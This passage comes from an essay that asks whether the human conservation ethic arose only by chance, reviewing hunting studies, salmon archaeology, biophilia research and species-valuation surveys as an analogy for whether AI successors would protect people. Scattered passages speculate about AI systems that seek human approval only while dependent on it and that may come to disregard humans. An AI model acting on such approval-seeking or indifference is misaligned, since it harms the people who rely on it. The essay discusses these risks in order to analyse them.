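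Alvard (1995), in *Shotguns and sustainable hunting in the Neotropics*, then compared this Piro village with a Machiguenga village inside a national park, where people could legally hunt only with traditional weapons. Shotgun hunts yielded about 1.4 kg of meat an hour and bow hunts about 0.3 kg. Yet the two villages took almost the same amount per person, 247 and 244 grams a day, because the Piro used their guns mainly to save time. The Piro village took more game in total, about 53 kg a day against 21, because it had 213 people over the age of three and a half and the Machiguenga village had 85. Spider monkeys and howler monkeys had almost disappeared around the Piro village.

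Monkeys were still much more common around the Machiguenga village. Alvard attributed this to the village having too few people to do more harm, rather than to deliberate restraint.

Two villages are too few to represent the whole Amazon, though *Revisiting Optimal Foraging Theory (OFT) in a Changing Amazon*, a later study of Maijuna hunters in northeastern Peru, also found that their choice of prey generally followed the theory of efficient hunting. The more serious limitation is that Alvard measured only behavior. A Piro hunter might regret the disappearance of spider monkeys and still shoot one of the last for food. Alvard's results are evidence against the self-sacrificing restraint that the ethic requires, but they do not show that the hunters felt no regret.

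### Six thousand years of salmon

Other researchers think that this approach has stacked the deck. Campbell and Butler (2010), in *Fishes and Loaves?*, examined 220,000 animal remains from 19 archaeological sites on the northwest coast of North America. Salmon were the most valuable fish, so if people had overfished them, salmon bones should make up a falling share of the fish bones over time. Campbell and Butler found no such decline over more than 6,000 years, although the human population apparently grew. The share of deer, elk and similar large animals did not fall either, and at coastal sites it rose. (A share can stay level while everything declines together, so this is good evidence of sustainable use but not conclusive.)

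Campbell and Butler argue that a double standard makes conservation almost impossible to demonstrate. Researchers would readily have concluded from a decline in salmon that these people were not conservationists, but when the salmon do not decline, they ask for proof that people intended it, which old bones can hardly provide. Campbell and Butler prefer to ask separately whether people gave something up to manage a resource and whether the resource lasted.

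A lack of proof that a society intended to conserve wildlife does not show that it had no such intent, but a benefit to wildlife does not prove intent either. *Conservation or Co-evolution?* (Codding, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2014) describes such a benefit in Western Australia, where Martu hunters burn patches of grassland, mostly to find the burrows of monitor lizards. The researchers counted kangaroo droppings across 15 hunting regions and found that kangaroos were most numerous where people burned and hunted a moderate amount. The fires create a patchwork of old grass and fresh shoots, which seems to help kangaroos more than moderate hunting harms them.

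Ancient DNA can sometimes give better evidence of intent. Morin, Royle and colleagues (2021), in *Indigenous sex-selective salmon harvesting demonstrates pre-contact marine resource management in Burrard Inlet*, used it to determine the sex of salmon from bones found at four settlements near present-day Vancouver, dating from about 400 BC to AD 1200. One male can fertilize the eggs of many females, so a village that eats mainly males can take more fish without reducing the next generation. Among the chum salmon, one site had 26 males and 11 females, and another had seven males and no females. If people had caught the sexes equally, the chance of all seven fish being the same sex would be 2 × (½)⁷, or about 1.6%. The other two sites showed no bias.

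The ancient fishers apparently applied Newton's reasoning about the poultry yard centuries before any European reached the coast. A Tla'amin chief later explained that his people spared female salmon "to make more". A Sts'ailes elder gave the same reason but added that males have more meat, and Morin and colleagues say they cannot be certain what the ancient fishers had in mind. If the fishers did mean to keep the runs going, they meet Smith and Wishnie's design requirement, though they were still protecting their own winter food.

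### Animals as kin

Recent writing on Indigenous stewardship suggests that food is not its only motive. *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* describes how many Indigenous communities regard other species as kin and see caring for their territory as a responsibility they are born with. The Tsleil-Waututh, whose ancestors lived around Burrard Inlet, tell a story in which two boys mistreat salmon and a chief punishes them by making the fish disappear until the boys learn respect. People who think of salmon this way might well regard the extinction of salmon as a wrong done to the fish.

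In *Sitting by the Fire*, a study of Dene communities in northern Canada, participants spoke of protecting Mother Earth for future generations. One said that people must look after the places that "help make us healthy, thriving people". The good of the land is hard to separate here from the good of the people, so asking whether the Dene value a species "in itself" may impose a distinction that matters more to Western philosophers than to them.

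Researchers have studied the results of this stewardship more than the reasons for it. *Practices for Braiding Indigenous Knowledges and Western Sciences* reports that conservation led by or with Indigenous peoples differs in its objectives from more Western projects and has better outcomes than they do. Brittain, Alatorre and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling conditions for conservation on Indigenous and community lands*, mapped 182 articles about forests and found that research had focused mostly on forest cover and quality. They identify effects on particular species as a major gap.

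Kinship is the best candidate for a separate origin of the ethic, but its age is hard to establish. The people researchers interview today have lived alongside Western conservation for generations, and the Algonquian case shows that older beliefs about respect could have quite different consequences. The oral histories may well preserve something older, but settling the question would take evidence from before contact about a species that people knew they could lose.

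### Wealth as the cause

Perhaps any society develops a conservation ethic once it is comfortable. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up with material security care less about income and safety and more about quality of life, including the environment. If so, Victorian Britain was merely early, and other societies would have developed the same ethic as they grew rich.

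International surveys do not fit Inglehart's theory well. In 2008 the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard York compared a 1992 Gallup survey with three rounds of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The results varied with the question, and people in richer countries were not consistently more concerned about the environment. Inglehart had already modified his theory in 1995, suggesting that people in poor countries worry about the environment because their air and water are dirty, while people in rich countries worry because their values have changed.

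That modification may be correct, and it limits what we can learn from the surveys about concern for species. Someone who wants the local river cleaned up may not care whether a distant frog species survives. Dunlap and York's results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that environmental concern in general requires wealth than against the narrower idea that the conservation ethic does. The surveys also cannot show whether the ethic arose independently, because by the 1990s people almost everywhere could have heard of endangered species.

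Imperial Rome is an older counterexample. It was rich by the standards of its time, and its rulers spent some of that wealth importing wild animals to kill in the arena.

### The comparison with abolition

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses a similar problem in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, with the abolition of slavery as his main example of a contingent moral change. Slavery was normal in large parts of the world for thousands of years, and the campaign that did most to end it grew from a fairly small network. Quakers played a crucial part in that network, including Benjamin Lay, who harangued slave-owning fellow Quakers in Pennsylvania.

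MacAskill is unconvinced by the view that economic change would have ended slavery anyway, because plantations were still profitable when Britain acted against slavery. He thinks slavery could plausibly have survived into a world with modern technology. Historians disagree, and some give much more weight to economics or to resistance by enslaved people, who overthrew slavery in Haiti in a revolution that began in 1791.

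The early history of species protection looks similar, with a small circle of campaigners whose ideas spread by contact. If anything, abolition should have arisen independently in more places than species protection. Enslaved people could argue, escape and rebel, so every slave society had opponents of slavery living in it, whereas a species like the great auk could not argue for its own protection. Humans could argue with AI successors, which makes their position more like that of enslaved people than that of the auk, though the arguments might not move the AIs.

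### How many origins

The evidence suggests that many societies independently learned to manage a stock so that it lasts, and that at least one outside Europe, in India, came to protect animals out of concern for their lives. There is firm evidence for only one origin of the conservation ethic itself, the Victorian origin of species protection. Indigenous traditions of kinship could add several more, if they included regret at the loss of a whole species before outsiders brought the idea.

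Having only one firm case of a society developing the conservation ethic independently is limited evidence that the ethic is contingent, because few other societies had a fair chance to do the same. They first had to know that species could go extinct, and after Cuvier that knowledge spread along the same routes as the ethic. The ethic also spread easily, which may mean that people in many cultures are ready to accept it once they hear of it, although colonial governments imposed some of the early rules by force.

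Even if twenty societies had reached this aim independently, the missing premise would remain in doubt, because their members would all have had the same kind of brain, the same long childhood in the care of others, and perhaps the same inborn attraction to living things.

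## Biophilia and the sense of beauty

If people are born with an attraction to living things, Ashoka, the Tsleil-Waututh and the Victorian bird lovers could all have drawn on it, but an AI system would have to acquire it some other way. The biologist Edward O. Wilson gave this idea its best-known form in his 1984 book *Biophilia*, a word the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm had already used for a passionate love of everything alive. Wilson defined biophilia as "our innate tendency to focus upon life and life-like forms" and sometimes to bond with them emotionally. He hoped it could support an ethic of conservation, because a need that everyone has would be harder to dispute than the economic value of a forest.

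*Biophilia as Evolutionary Adaptation* (Barbiero and Berto, 2021) traces biophilia to the period, about 95% of human history, when people lived by hunting and gathering. People who noticed which places offered food and shelter, and who wanted to settle there, would have left more descendants. Farming and cities came too recently to change these inclinations much, so a person living in a tower block may still relax at the sight of trees.

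Wilson included fear in biophilia as well as affection, and snakes were his main example. Monkeys raised in laboratories do not fear snakes at first, but quickly learn to after watching a wild-born monkey react with alarm. When the psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited videos to make a monkey seem equally terrified of flowers, the monkeys watching did not learn to fear flowers. Evolution seems to have given them a readiness to learn this fear rather than the fear itself. Wilson thought human attraction to nature worked in a similar way, and called biophilia "not a single instinct but a complex of learning rules".

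On this version of the biophilia hypothesis, people need both an inherited bias and suitable experience to become attached to living things. A learner without the bias could become attached to machines as easily as to animals, depending on what it learned from. An AI system has no ancestors whose survival depended on noticing animals, so it would have no reason to develop biophilia on its own. It could still pick up something similar from human writing, much of which expresses fondness for animals.

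### Is the hypothesis too broad to refute?

Joye and De Block (2011), in *'Nature and I are Two'*, argue that environmental ethics has little to gain from Wilson's idea. They object first that people can interpret it in various, even conflicting, ways. If love of kittens and horror of spiders both count as biophilia, it is hard to think of a feeling about animals that would count against it. Gaekwad, Sal Moslehian and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Emotional Evidence for the Biophilia Hypothesis*, report the definition that Joye and De Block ended up with, which covers any inherited tendency, strong or weak, to feel some emotion about something that resembles a living thing. Joye and De Block also argue that other hypotheses can often explain the evidence, and that the evolutionary reasoning is unclear and sometimes inaccurate.

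Some of Wilson's allies admitted that the idea was vague. Kellert (1993), introducing a collection of essays he edited with Wilson, compared the contributors to the blind men in the story about the elephant. They were convinced that the beast existed but had "little detailed understanding" of its shape.

One reply is that biophilia covers several separate mechanisms, which researchers can test one at a time. Gaekwad and colleagues suggest that the biophilia hypothesis may have to be broad because people deal with nature in many ways. They propose gathering evidence for or against it by testing narrower theories, such as that natural scenes help people recover from stress.

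Splitting biophilia into parts seems a reasonable way to study it, just as vision can be studied even though color and depth depend on different processes. But evidence for one part then no longer supports the others. People might well have an inherited response that calms them among trees and still feel nothing about the loss of a frog. Anyone who expects AI successors to share human biophilia would therefore have to say which part they mean.

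### What a twin study can show

Chang, Cox and colleagues (2022), in *People's desire to be in nature and how they experience it*, tested whether genes influence the attraction. They surveyed 2,306 British twins (764 identical and 389 fraternal pairs). The twins rated six statements from 1 to 5 about how comfortable they felt in nature and how much they wanted to be there. They also reported how often they visited parks, countryside and their own gardens.

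Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If *A* is the proportion of variation that comes from genes and *C* is the proportion that comes from a shared upbringing, the correlation between identical twins should be *A* + *C*, and the correlation between fraternal twins should be *A*/2 + *C*. Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one and doubling the result gives *A*. For example, with invented correlations of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.27 for fraternal twins, *A* would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.27) = 0.46.

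Chang and colleagues used a more elaborate model based on the same logic. They estimated the heritability of the desire to be in nature at 46% (95% confidence interval 26% to 67%) and that of the frequency of visits to public natural spaces at 48%. A shared upbringing made almost no detectable difference. The remaining variation came from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

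The sample was 89% female, and the average age was 60, so a childhood influence might have worn off. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that identical twins may agree more closely than fraternal twins about what counts as nature, which could have inflated their estimates.

Even if the 46% is exactly right, it doesn't show that humans share an instinct. Heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people. Almost everyone inherits genes for growing two legs, and most people with fewer have lost one through accident or disease, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. If everyone inherited exactly the same love of nature, its heritability would be zero too. The twin study suggests that people inherit different amounts of it, but doesn't show whether everyone has some.

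Gunnarsson and Hedblom point out in *Biophilia revisited* (2023) that a heritability estimate like this one is valid only for the population studied. In a country where half the children grew up beside a forest and half never saw one, experience might account for much more of the differences between people.

### Moods in forests and cities

The most extensive evidence for a common response comes from experiments on mood. Gaekwad and colleagues combined 49 studies with 3,201 participants, who spent time in natural and urban settings or looked at pictures or videos of them. Positive feelings were 0.86 standard deviations higher after nature than after the city, and negative feelings were 0.67 lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.86 means that the average person felt better after nature than about 80% of people did after the city.

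That is probably an overestimate. One study reported a difference of 6.47 standard deviations after participants had viewed scenes in a laboratory for two and a half minutes. If that were accurate, almost nobody in the city group would have felt as good as anyone in the nature group. Gaekwad and colleagues kept the study because they found no valid reason to exclude it. In the 20 studies that measured mood both before and after, the effect on positive feelings was 0.63, which is still substantial.

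The cause of the effect is harder to identify. Someone who feels better in a park than beside a busy road may like trees, dislike traffic, or both. Gaekwad and colleagues acknowledge that several other theories would predict the same result. The participants in 42 of the 49 studies were university students, so most of them had also grown up learning that a walk in the woods is good for you.

The studies also provide little evidence about species. In 25 of them, the only natural settings were places people had created, typically city parks. If a mown lawn with a few imported trees is enough to improve someone's mood, that person could enjoy the full benefit while most of the world's species disappeared.

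Individual responses also vary widely. Gunnarsson and Hedblom describe a Japanese experiment that measured the heart rhythms of 485 young men in forests and cities. The expected calming response was stronger in the forest for 316 of them, or 65%. The other 35% did not show this increase, which counts against the idea that everyone has the response.

### Children in North Carolina and Kinshasa

In *Biophilia as a temperament trait, not a universal*, Woods, Hare and colleagues (2026) propose that biophilia is like sociability in that everyone falls somewhere on a scale, with some people near the bottom. They tested 295 children aged 3 to 13, 124 of them at a zoo in North Carolina and 171 at a bonobo sanctuary near Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

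The children rated their fear of ten kinds of animal, from 0 (not afraid) to 2 (very afraid). They also chose between pairs of pictures, such as a rainforest and Paris, a garden full of flowers for pollinators and a lawn, or a group of butterflies and a group that included beetles. A child who always picked the option with more biodiversity scored 1, and a child who never did scored 0.

The average for gardens was about 0.4 in both countries. For the animals children would welcome near home, it was 0.52 in the American group and 0.41 in the Congolese group, and for places they would like to visit, it was 0.46 and 0.28. The American children had come to a zoo with their families, so they may have been keener on wildlife than most children. Some children loved nature, including a five-year-old who said he kept choosing the forest because he loved forests. Others had practical reasons for avoiding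 it, such as an eleven-year-old Congolese girl who preferred the city because the other place might have a crocodile.

Woods and colleagues found that fear and attraction were unrelated in both countries, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.13. They had predicted that the two would be opposite ends of one scale, so that braver children would like nature more. Children who feared beetles were no less willing to choose the group that included beetles. One girl feared seven of the ten animals but liked visiting the forest because there were trees to protect her.

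This is mildly encouraging for the conservation ethic, since it suggests that people can value a creature that frightens them. It also means that an AI system without inherited fears would not be fond of animals by default and might be indifferent to them.

The low scores are weaker evidence against a universal attraction than they look. While piloting the test, the researchers looked for pairs in which more than 75% of children chose the same picture, and replaced pairs that were not working well. This helps measure how children differ, but it removes questions on which nearly all of them agree. If almost every child prefers a living meadow to bare concrete, a test built this way would tend to miss that preference. The alternatives were also attractive, and a child who would rather visit Paris than a rainforest may still love animals.

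The comparison between countries is also uncertain. The Congolese children were older on average, all lived in a huge city, and had come with their schools, whereas the American children's parents had paid for tickets. Woods and colleagues also tested only two of their four criteria for a temperament trait: that it varies between individuals and that it appears early. They have yet to show that it is stable over time or has a physiological marker. Still, the study counts against the strong form of Wilson's claim, that children everywhere are reliably drawn to more life rather than less.

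### Why animals and landscapes look beautiful

The psychology of cuteness offers the clearest biological account of why people find some animals attractive. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that adults respond to features typical of babies, including a large head, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and short limbs. Human infants are helpless for years, so adults who found these features appealing would have taken better care of their children. In 2009 Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce the features. Students rated the exaggerated versions as cuter and said they felt a stronger desire to look after them. Marta Borgi and colleagues found in 2014 that children aged three to six also judged dogs and cats cuter when their faces were more babyish.

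On this account, people's affection for a seal pup is a side effect of a response that evolved for human babies. This response also affects which species people choose to protect. AI successors would have no helpless infants of their own, so they would have no similar reason to develop it. They could learn to predict which animals people find cute without feeling affection for them.

The evidence for evolutionary accounts of landscape preference is weaker. The geographer Jay Appleton proposed that people like places where they can see without being seen, which would have helped early humans both hunt and avoid predators. Others have argued that people prefer grassland with scattered trees because humans evolved on the African savanna. But human ancestors lived in many habitats, including dense forest. In a 1982 experiment, John Balling and John Falk found that younger children preferred savanna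 but older ones did not, and several later studies did not find the preference at all.

Taste in landscape can also change much faster than biology. Many English writers of the seventeenth century thought mountains were ugly, and compared them to warts and rubbish heaps. Within about 150 years, their successors were crossing Europe to admire the Alps. In *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory* (1959), the critic Marjorie Hope Nicolson connected this change with new ideas in theology, philosophy and science. If she is right, at least part of the human sense of natural beauty depends on history as well as on inherited responses.

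The physicist David Deutsch argues instead, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that some standards of beauty are objective. Flowers evolved to attract insects, whose brains are very different from ours, yet people find flowers beautiful too. Deutsch thinks this is because a signal between two very different species has to rely on objective standards. If he is right, an AI might come to recognize the same standards.

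Flowers are an imperfect test of this, however. Bees and humans both inherited nervous systems that pick out strong contrasts and symmetry, and people have bred garden flowers for centuries to suit human taste. Some flowers attract flies by smelling of rotten meat, a smell few people like. Even if Deutsch is right about flowers, his argument would not extend to animals that people find ugly, such as leeches.

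### Beauty that depends on knowledge

The Canadian philosopher Allen Carlson offers an account of natural beauty that relies much less on inherited taste. In a series of papers beginning in 1979, he argued that appreciating nature properly requires knowing what it is, much as appreciating a painting properly requires knowing something about its tradition. Someone who judges a cubist portrait as a failed attempt at realism, for example, misunderstands it. For nature, Carlson argued, the relevant knowledge comes from natural history and science.

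In one of Carlson's examples, a whale may seem lumbering and a bit oafish to someone who thinks it is a fish, but seen as a mammal it is graceful and majestic. Carlson rejects treating a landscape like a picture, because a landscape is neither flat nor still and nobody composed it. He also thinks wild nature, correctly understood, is always beautiful in some way. This makes his view a more promising basis for conservation than cuteness, because it applies to leeches and swamps as well as to seal pups.

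Noël Carroll, another philosopher, objects that people can respond appropriately to nature without any science. A person who stands beside a huge waterfall and feels its grandeur has made no mistake, even if they know nothing about geology. Some evidence also suggests that facts are not the main way people come to care about nature. The study *Beyond knowing nature* identifies contact, emotion, compassion, meaning and beauty as pathways to feeling connected to it.

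Carroll's objection matters less for nonhuman minds. Even if Carlson is wrong that appreciation always requires knowledge, knowledge could still make one kind of appreciation possible. A mind with no human senses could know more biology than any human. It could understand how a parasite's life cycle fits three different hosts, or how one ancient gene helps to build both a fly's eye and a mouse's. Biologists often call such things beautiful, and mathematicians say the same of proofs, which they don't perceive through the senses.

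But Carlson's theory is about what makes appreciation correct. It doesn't imply that everyone with the knowledge will appreciate anything. A student can learn the whale's anatomy for an exam and remain bored by it. An AI system could likewise recognize that an ecosystem is intricate and place no value on it, just as it could investigate odd things without enjoying it. To share this sense of beauty, it would need the knowledge and some tendency to value what it understands.

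The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has described how a machine might have such a tendency. He proposes that an observer finds something interesting while learning to compress it, which means discovering patterns that let the observer describe the same data more briefly. Developers could reward an AI system for this kind of progress, and a rainforest would contain many patterns for it to discover. But because the reward comes from learning, it would fade as the system ran out of new patterns, until the rainforest was no more interesting to it than anything else it had finished learning about.

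An interest in knowledge also doesn't always require the living animal. Alfred Newton's first wish for the last great auk was that an artist draw it and an anatomist dissect it. An AI that valued species for their intricacy might be content with genomes and very detailed scans, and a human in the same position would have good reason to object.

### From liking nature to objecting to extinction

Someone who likes nature may enjoy being around it, be curious about it, or feel affection for particular animals. A person can have all these feelings without holding the conservation ethic, or hold the ethic without having any of them. In much of England, gray squirrels from North America have replaced the native red ones. A park visitor who likes squirrels has lost very little, because the park is still full of them. A conservationist thinks the loss of the red squirrels matters, and may favor killing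 gray squirrels to bring them back.

The history of the ethic also suggests that liking nature is not enough to make people conserve it. John Wolley's love of birds, for example, led him to collect their eggs. If biophilia evolved during the Stone Age, the people who wiped out the moa and Steller's sea cow had it, and so did everyone in the centuries before anyone objected to extinction. A trait that old can't by itself explain why the ethic appeared in the nineteenth century. Biophilia could help explain why so many people accepted the ethic once someone had proposed it, which is a smaller role than Wilson hoped for.

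In surveys, people who feel closer to nature report doing more for the environment. In 2020 Julie Whitburn, Wayne Linklater and Wokje Abrahamse combined 37 samples totaling 13,237 people and found a correlation of 0.42 between the two. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in connection to nature account for about 18% of the variation in behavior. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64% of people with above-average connection also do more than average for the environment, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

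That is a fairly strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but the behavior includes recycling and saving energy, and it is mostly self-reported. The correlation with wanting to save an obscure species could be much lower.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Soga and Gaston (2026) argue in *Breaking the intergenerational cycle of extinction of experience* that people who lose everyday contact with nature become less attached to it and less supportive of conservation. If so, conservation could lose support as more people move to cities, even though their genes stay the same. But people who already care about nature also seek it out. Chang and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.59 between the genetic influences on wanting to be in nature and those on visiting it, so part of the link between contact and concern may come from inherited differences.

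Experiments that ask people to give something up avoid some of these problems. In 2021 Bowie and colleagues reported that 1,088 children in Congo, China and the United States showed no sign of being intrinsically motivated to donate tokens to save a forest. Even children at a conservation summer camp, who presumably liked nature more than most, donated only when the researchers rewarded donations with candy or punished keeping the tokens with a delay. Children's choices don't reliably predict what they will value as adults, and a token may have seemed more real to them than a distant forest. But if attraction to nature led directly to a willingness to make sacrifices for it, one would expect to see that willingness at the summer camp.

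## Existence value and guilt

Many people who pay to protect a species never expect to see it. A donor in Ohio who gives money to save a deep-sea fish gets neither a calming walk nor the sight of a beautiful animal, so biophilia and a sense of beauty don't explain the gift very well. The donor may want the fish to go on existing, or may feel guilty about what people have done to it. Both motives seem to depend less on the human senses than a liking for trees does, so an AI system might find them easier to share.

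### How existence came to count as a value

In 1958 the American economist John Krutilla co-wrote a book on how to judge whether a dam was worth building. He counted electricity, flood control and navigation as benefits, and treated the beauty of an undammed valley as outside economics. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how Krutilla, a keen outdoorsman, came to regret this.

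In his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered", Krutilla argued that the costs of a dam include whatever people would have given to keep the valley as it was, even if they never meant to visit it. He described people who felt "acute distress and a sense of genuine relative impoverishment" at the loss of a species, and who valued the "mere existence" of biological variety. Economists now call this *existence value*, the worth people place on something existing, apart from any use they will make of it. (Krutilla also discussed option value, the worth of keeping something in case it proves useful later.) He expected the case for preservation to grow stronger over time, because industry keeps finding substitutes for scarce raw materials but cannot reproduce natural wonders like the Grand Canyon.

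The ecologist Aldo Leopold had complained that when a species with no economic use was in danger, the people who loved it would "invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". Christopher Sykes's speech about seabirds and shipwrecks may be an example. Leopold concluded that conservation needed an ethic that went beyond economics. Krutilla answered that people who love a species need no subterfuge, because their love is already an economic value.

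The concept of existence value let economists include the conservation ethic in their analyses, but it did not explain the ethic. One person may want a frog to exist because God made it, another because it is beautiful, and a third because people have drained its ponds. Economists would record all three as existence value, since none of these people plans to use the frog. An AI system might share one of these reasons but not the others.

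### What people say they would pay

The existence of a frog species has no market price, so economists have to ask people what it is worth to them. In a stated-preference survey, the interviewer describes the species, what threatens it, and what a proposed program would do. The interviewer explains how the household would pay, for example through a one-time tax, and asks either the most it would pay or how it would vote on the program at a stated price. Researchers average the answers and multiply by the number of households. An average of $30 across 100 million households comes to $3 billion.

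If people only vote yes or no, researchers offer different prices to different groups and work out the average amount people would pay from the share who vote yes at each price. Suppose 60% would pay $10, 40% would pay $50 and 10% would pay $100. Then 20% would pay at least $10 but not $50, 30% would pay at least $50 but not $100, and 10% would pay $100 or more. Using the lowest amount in each range, and $0 for the remaining 40%, gives an average of 0.2 × $10 + 0.3 × $50 + 0.1 × $100 = $27.

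*The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) collects results from 31 American studies and converts them to 2006 dollars. Households in Wisconsin would pay about $8 a year to prevent the loss of the striped shiner, a kind of minnow. Households in Orange County, California, would pay about $28 a year for the Riverside fairy shrimp. Households in Hawaii would make single payments of about $166 for the monk seal and $240 for the humpback whale.

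Hardly anyone visits a fairy shrimp, so the $28 is probably close to pure existence value. But if the payments continued indefinitely and money earned 5% a year, they would equal a single payment of about $568 ($28.38 ÷ 0.05), more than twice what the Hawaiian households offered for the humpback whale. The surveys covered different people at different times, but it seems more likely that respondents named an amount that sounded reasonable than that Californians value fairy shrimp more than whales.

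Pannell Discussions' *The worth of wildlife* (2019), a summary by one of the researchers, reports a later review of 109 estimates from around the world. The average was a single payment of $414 per household. The difference between rich and poor countries was small and not statistically significant, which counts somewhat against the idea that only wealthy societies care about species. But people offered an average of $572 for charismatic species, such as pandas and elephants, and $106 for others. Much of what economists call existence value therefore seems to depend on the animal's appeal to human senses.

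The surveys were often poor, and Pannell told his colleagues that he wanted to cancel the economics degrees of the people responsible. Many surveys asked about "protecting" a species without saying what would happen to it otherwise.

Even in a careful survey, respondents say what they would pay for one species at a time. A household that would pay $106 for each of a thousand uncharismatic species would owe $106,000. Few households could afford that, even if they answered sincerely about each species.

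### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage with a survey, so it hired researchers to examine whether such surveys were accurate. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992).

Researchers gave questionnaires to 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaire described ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, where migrating waterfowl landed and died. It asked how much the household would pay in higher prices for a requirement that companies cover the ponds with wire nets. The three versions differed only in whether the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and each group read one version. After removing protest answers and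 extreme or missing ones, the researchers had between 281 and 288 answers in each group.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The differences between the averages could easily be due to chance. The gap between the smallest and largest programs is $8, with a margin of error of about $29, calculated from the published spread of the answers. The true gap could therefore be as much as $37, but even then people would have offered less than 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

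The same team ran a second survey, on oil spills, in which the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When researchers asked people whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes. When another group had to name its own figure, only 3% offered $1,000 or more. Under the averaging method above, the 34% alone would add $340 to the average household's supposed valuation.

### Paying to feel generous

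If people valued the birds, they should offer more money to save more of them, at least until they had saved enough. *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) proposed that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction. On this view, respondents imagine giving to a good cause and name a sum that would make them feel they had done their share. That feeling is about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so they offer about the same sum.

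Kahneman and Knetsch tested the idea by asking some people how much they would pay toward various public causes and others how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing. The satisfaction ratings predicted fairly well which causes people would pay more for. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if people felt better about helping some causes because they valued them more.

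Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions*, gave a somewhat different account, in which respondents use the dollar figure to express how strongly they feel about an issue. A respondent pictures one exhausted bird soaked in oil, feels upset and turns that feeling into a number. The picture is the same however many birds there are. Kahneman and colleagues noted similar patterns when jurors set punitive damages, although jurors are spending someone else's money and can hardly be getting the satisfaction of giving. This makes their account more plausible than moral satisfaction as a general explanation, though both could be true of the same survey.

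### The defense of the surveys

The US government had to decide whether courts could use these figures, and in 1992 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) called the result about the birds "very striking" and found it hard to reconcile with rational choice. It also described a possible defect in the survey, which told respondents that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and that 200,000 were "about 2%". Someone who noticed the percentages but skimmed the numbers could reasonably have thought that the programs were much the same.

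The panel set strict standards for future surveys. Interviews should preferably be face to face. Interviewers should describe the program exactly, ask people to vote yes or no at a stated price, and remind them that they could spend the money on something else. Designers also had to show that answers responded adequately to the size of the damage. Arrow and colleagues accepted that surveys tend to exaggerate what people would pay, but concluded that a survey meeting these standards could be "the starting point" for a court.

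Later surveys often found that people offered more for larger benefits. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson listed more than thirty such surveys. Carson had led the survey of the *Exxon Valdez* damage for the State of Alaska, so researchers on both sides of this dispute had worked for a party to the case. Richardson and Loomis likewise found that the size of the change in a species' population significantly affected how much people offered.

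People may offer only slightly more for a larger benefit. In one study they include, California households offered about $24 a year to increase the number of gray whales by 50% and about $27 to increase it by 100%. Doubling the increase raised households' offers by 12% and those of people who had come to watch the whales by 19%. The sample sizes for the two increases are identical, which suggests that the same people valued both, and Arrow and colleagues had warned that asking people about several sizes together would push them to answer consistently. The later surveys therefore refute the claim that people ignore quantity altogether, but moral satisfaction could still explain much of what people offer.

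Surveys also overstate how many people would pay. Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment on two Montana rivers where rare fish spawned. Researchers asked some people whether they would contribute to keep enough water flowing, and invited others to send money. Fewer people gave than said they would, but some did pay for fish they may never see, and they sent about as much as the others had promised.

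The bird survey is also a weaker test of the conservation ethic than it appears, because none of the birds belonged to an endangered species. Someone who cares only about keeping species in existence has no reason to pay $80 for 2,000 ducks, or to pay more for 200,000, if the species is safe either way. The people in the Atlanta malls were probably expressing sympathy for suffering birds, general approval of environmental causes, or both, so their answers are little evidence of how they would have valued the last few hundred of a species.

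### Which of these motives an AI could share

The two readings of the surveys lead to different predictions about AI successors. Let *x* be the money an agent has left after giving, and let *S* be 1 if a species survives and 0 if it dies out. An agent with a settled preference for the species' existence tries to maximize *x* + *vS*, where *v* is how much it cares. An agent that wants moral satisfaction tries to maximize *x* + *w*(*g*), where *g* is its own gift and *w* is the pleasure of giving it. If a stranger saves the species first, the agent that values existence is just as pleased and keeps its money, while the agent that wants satisfaction looks for another cause.

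The formula *x* + *vS* has no term for eyes, feelings or an audience. Any system able to tell whether a species exists could in principle have this goal, and would keep it when nobody was watching. Existence value is therefore the most promising human motive for anyone who hopes AI successors will protect people. But the formula also fits a preference for the existence of anything else, including things that leave no room for humans. It shows that an AI could hold the preference but gives no reason to expect that one will.

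The low offers for uncharismatic species are also discouraging, because they suggest that *v* depends largely on human senses, even though the formula doesn't include them. An AI without those senses would need another source for *v*.

Moral satisfaction looks less likely to carry over, because it depends on a pleasure that evolved in social animals. People who give are more attractive as friends and allies, which would explain why giving feels good. Developers could create something similar by accident. They train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and a system that learned to seek approval might behave generously whenever generosity earned a good rating. This would be poor protection from AI successors, which by definition no longer depend on human approval. They might still care about their reputation with one another, but that would protect people only if other AIs thought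 well of those who look after people.

### What guilt is for

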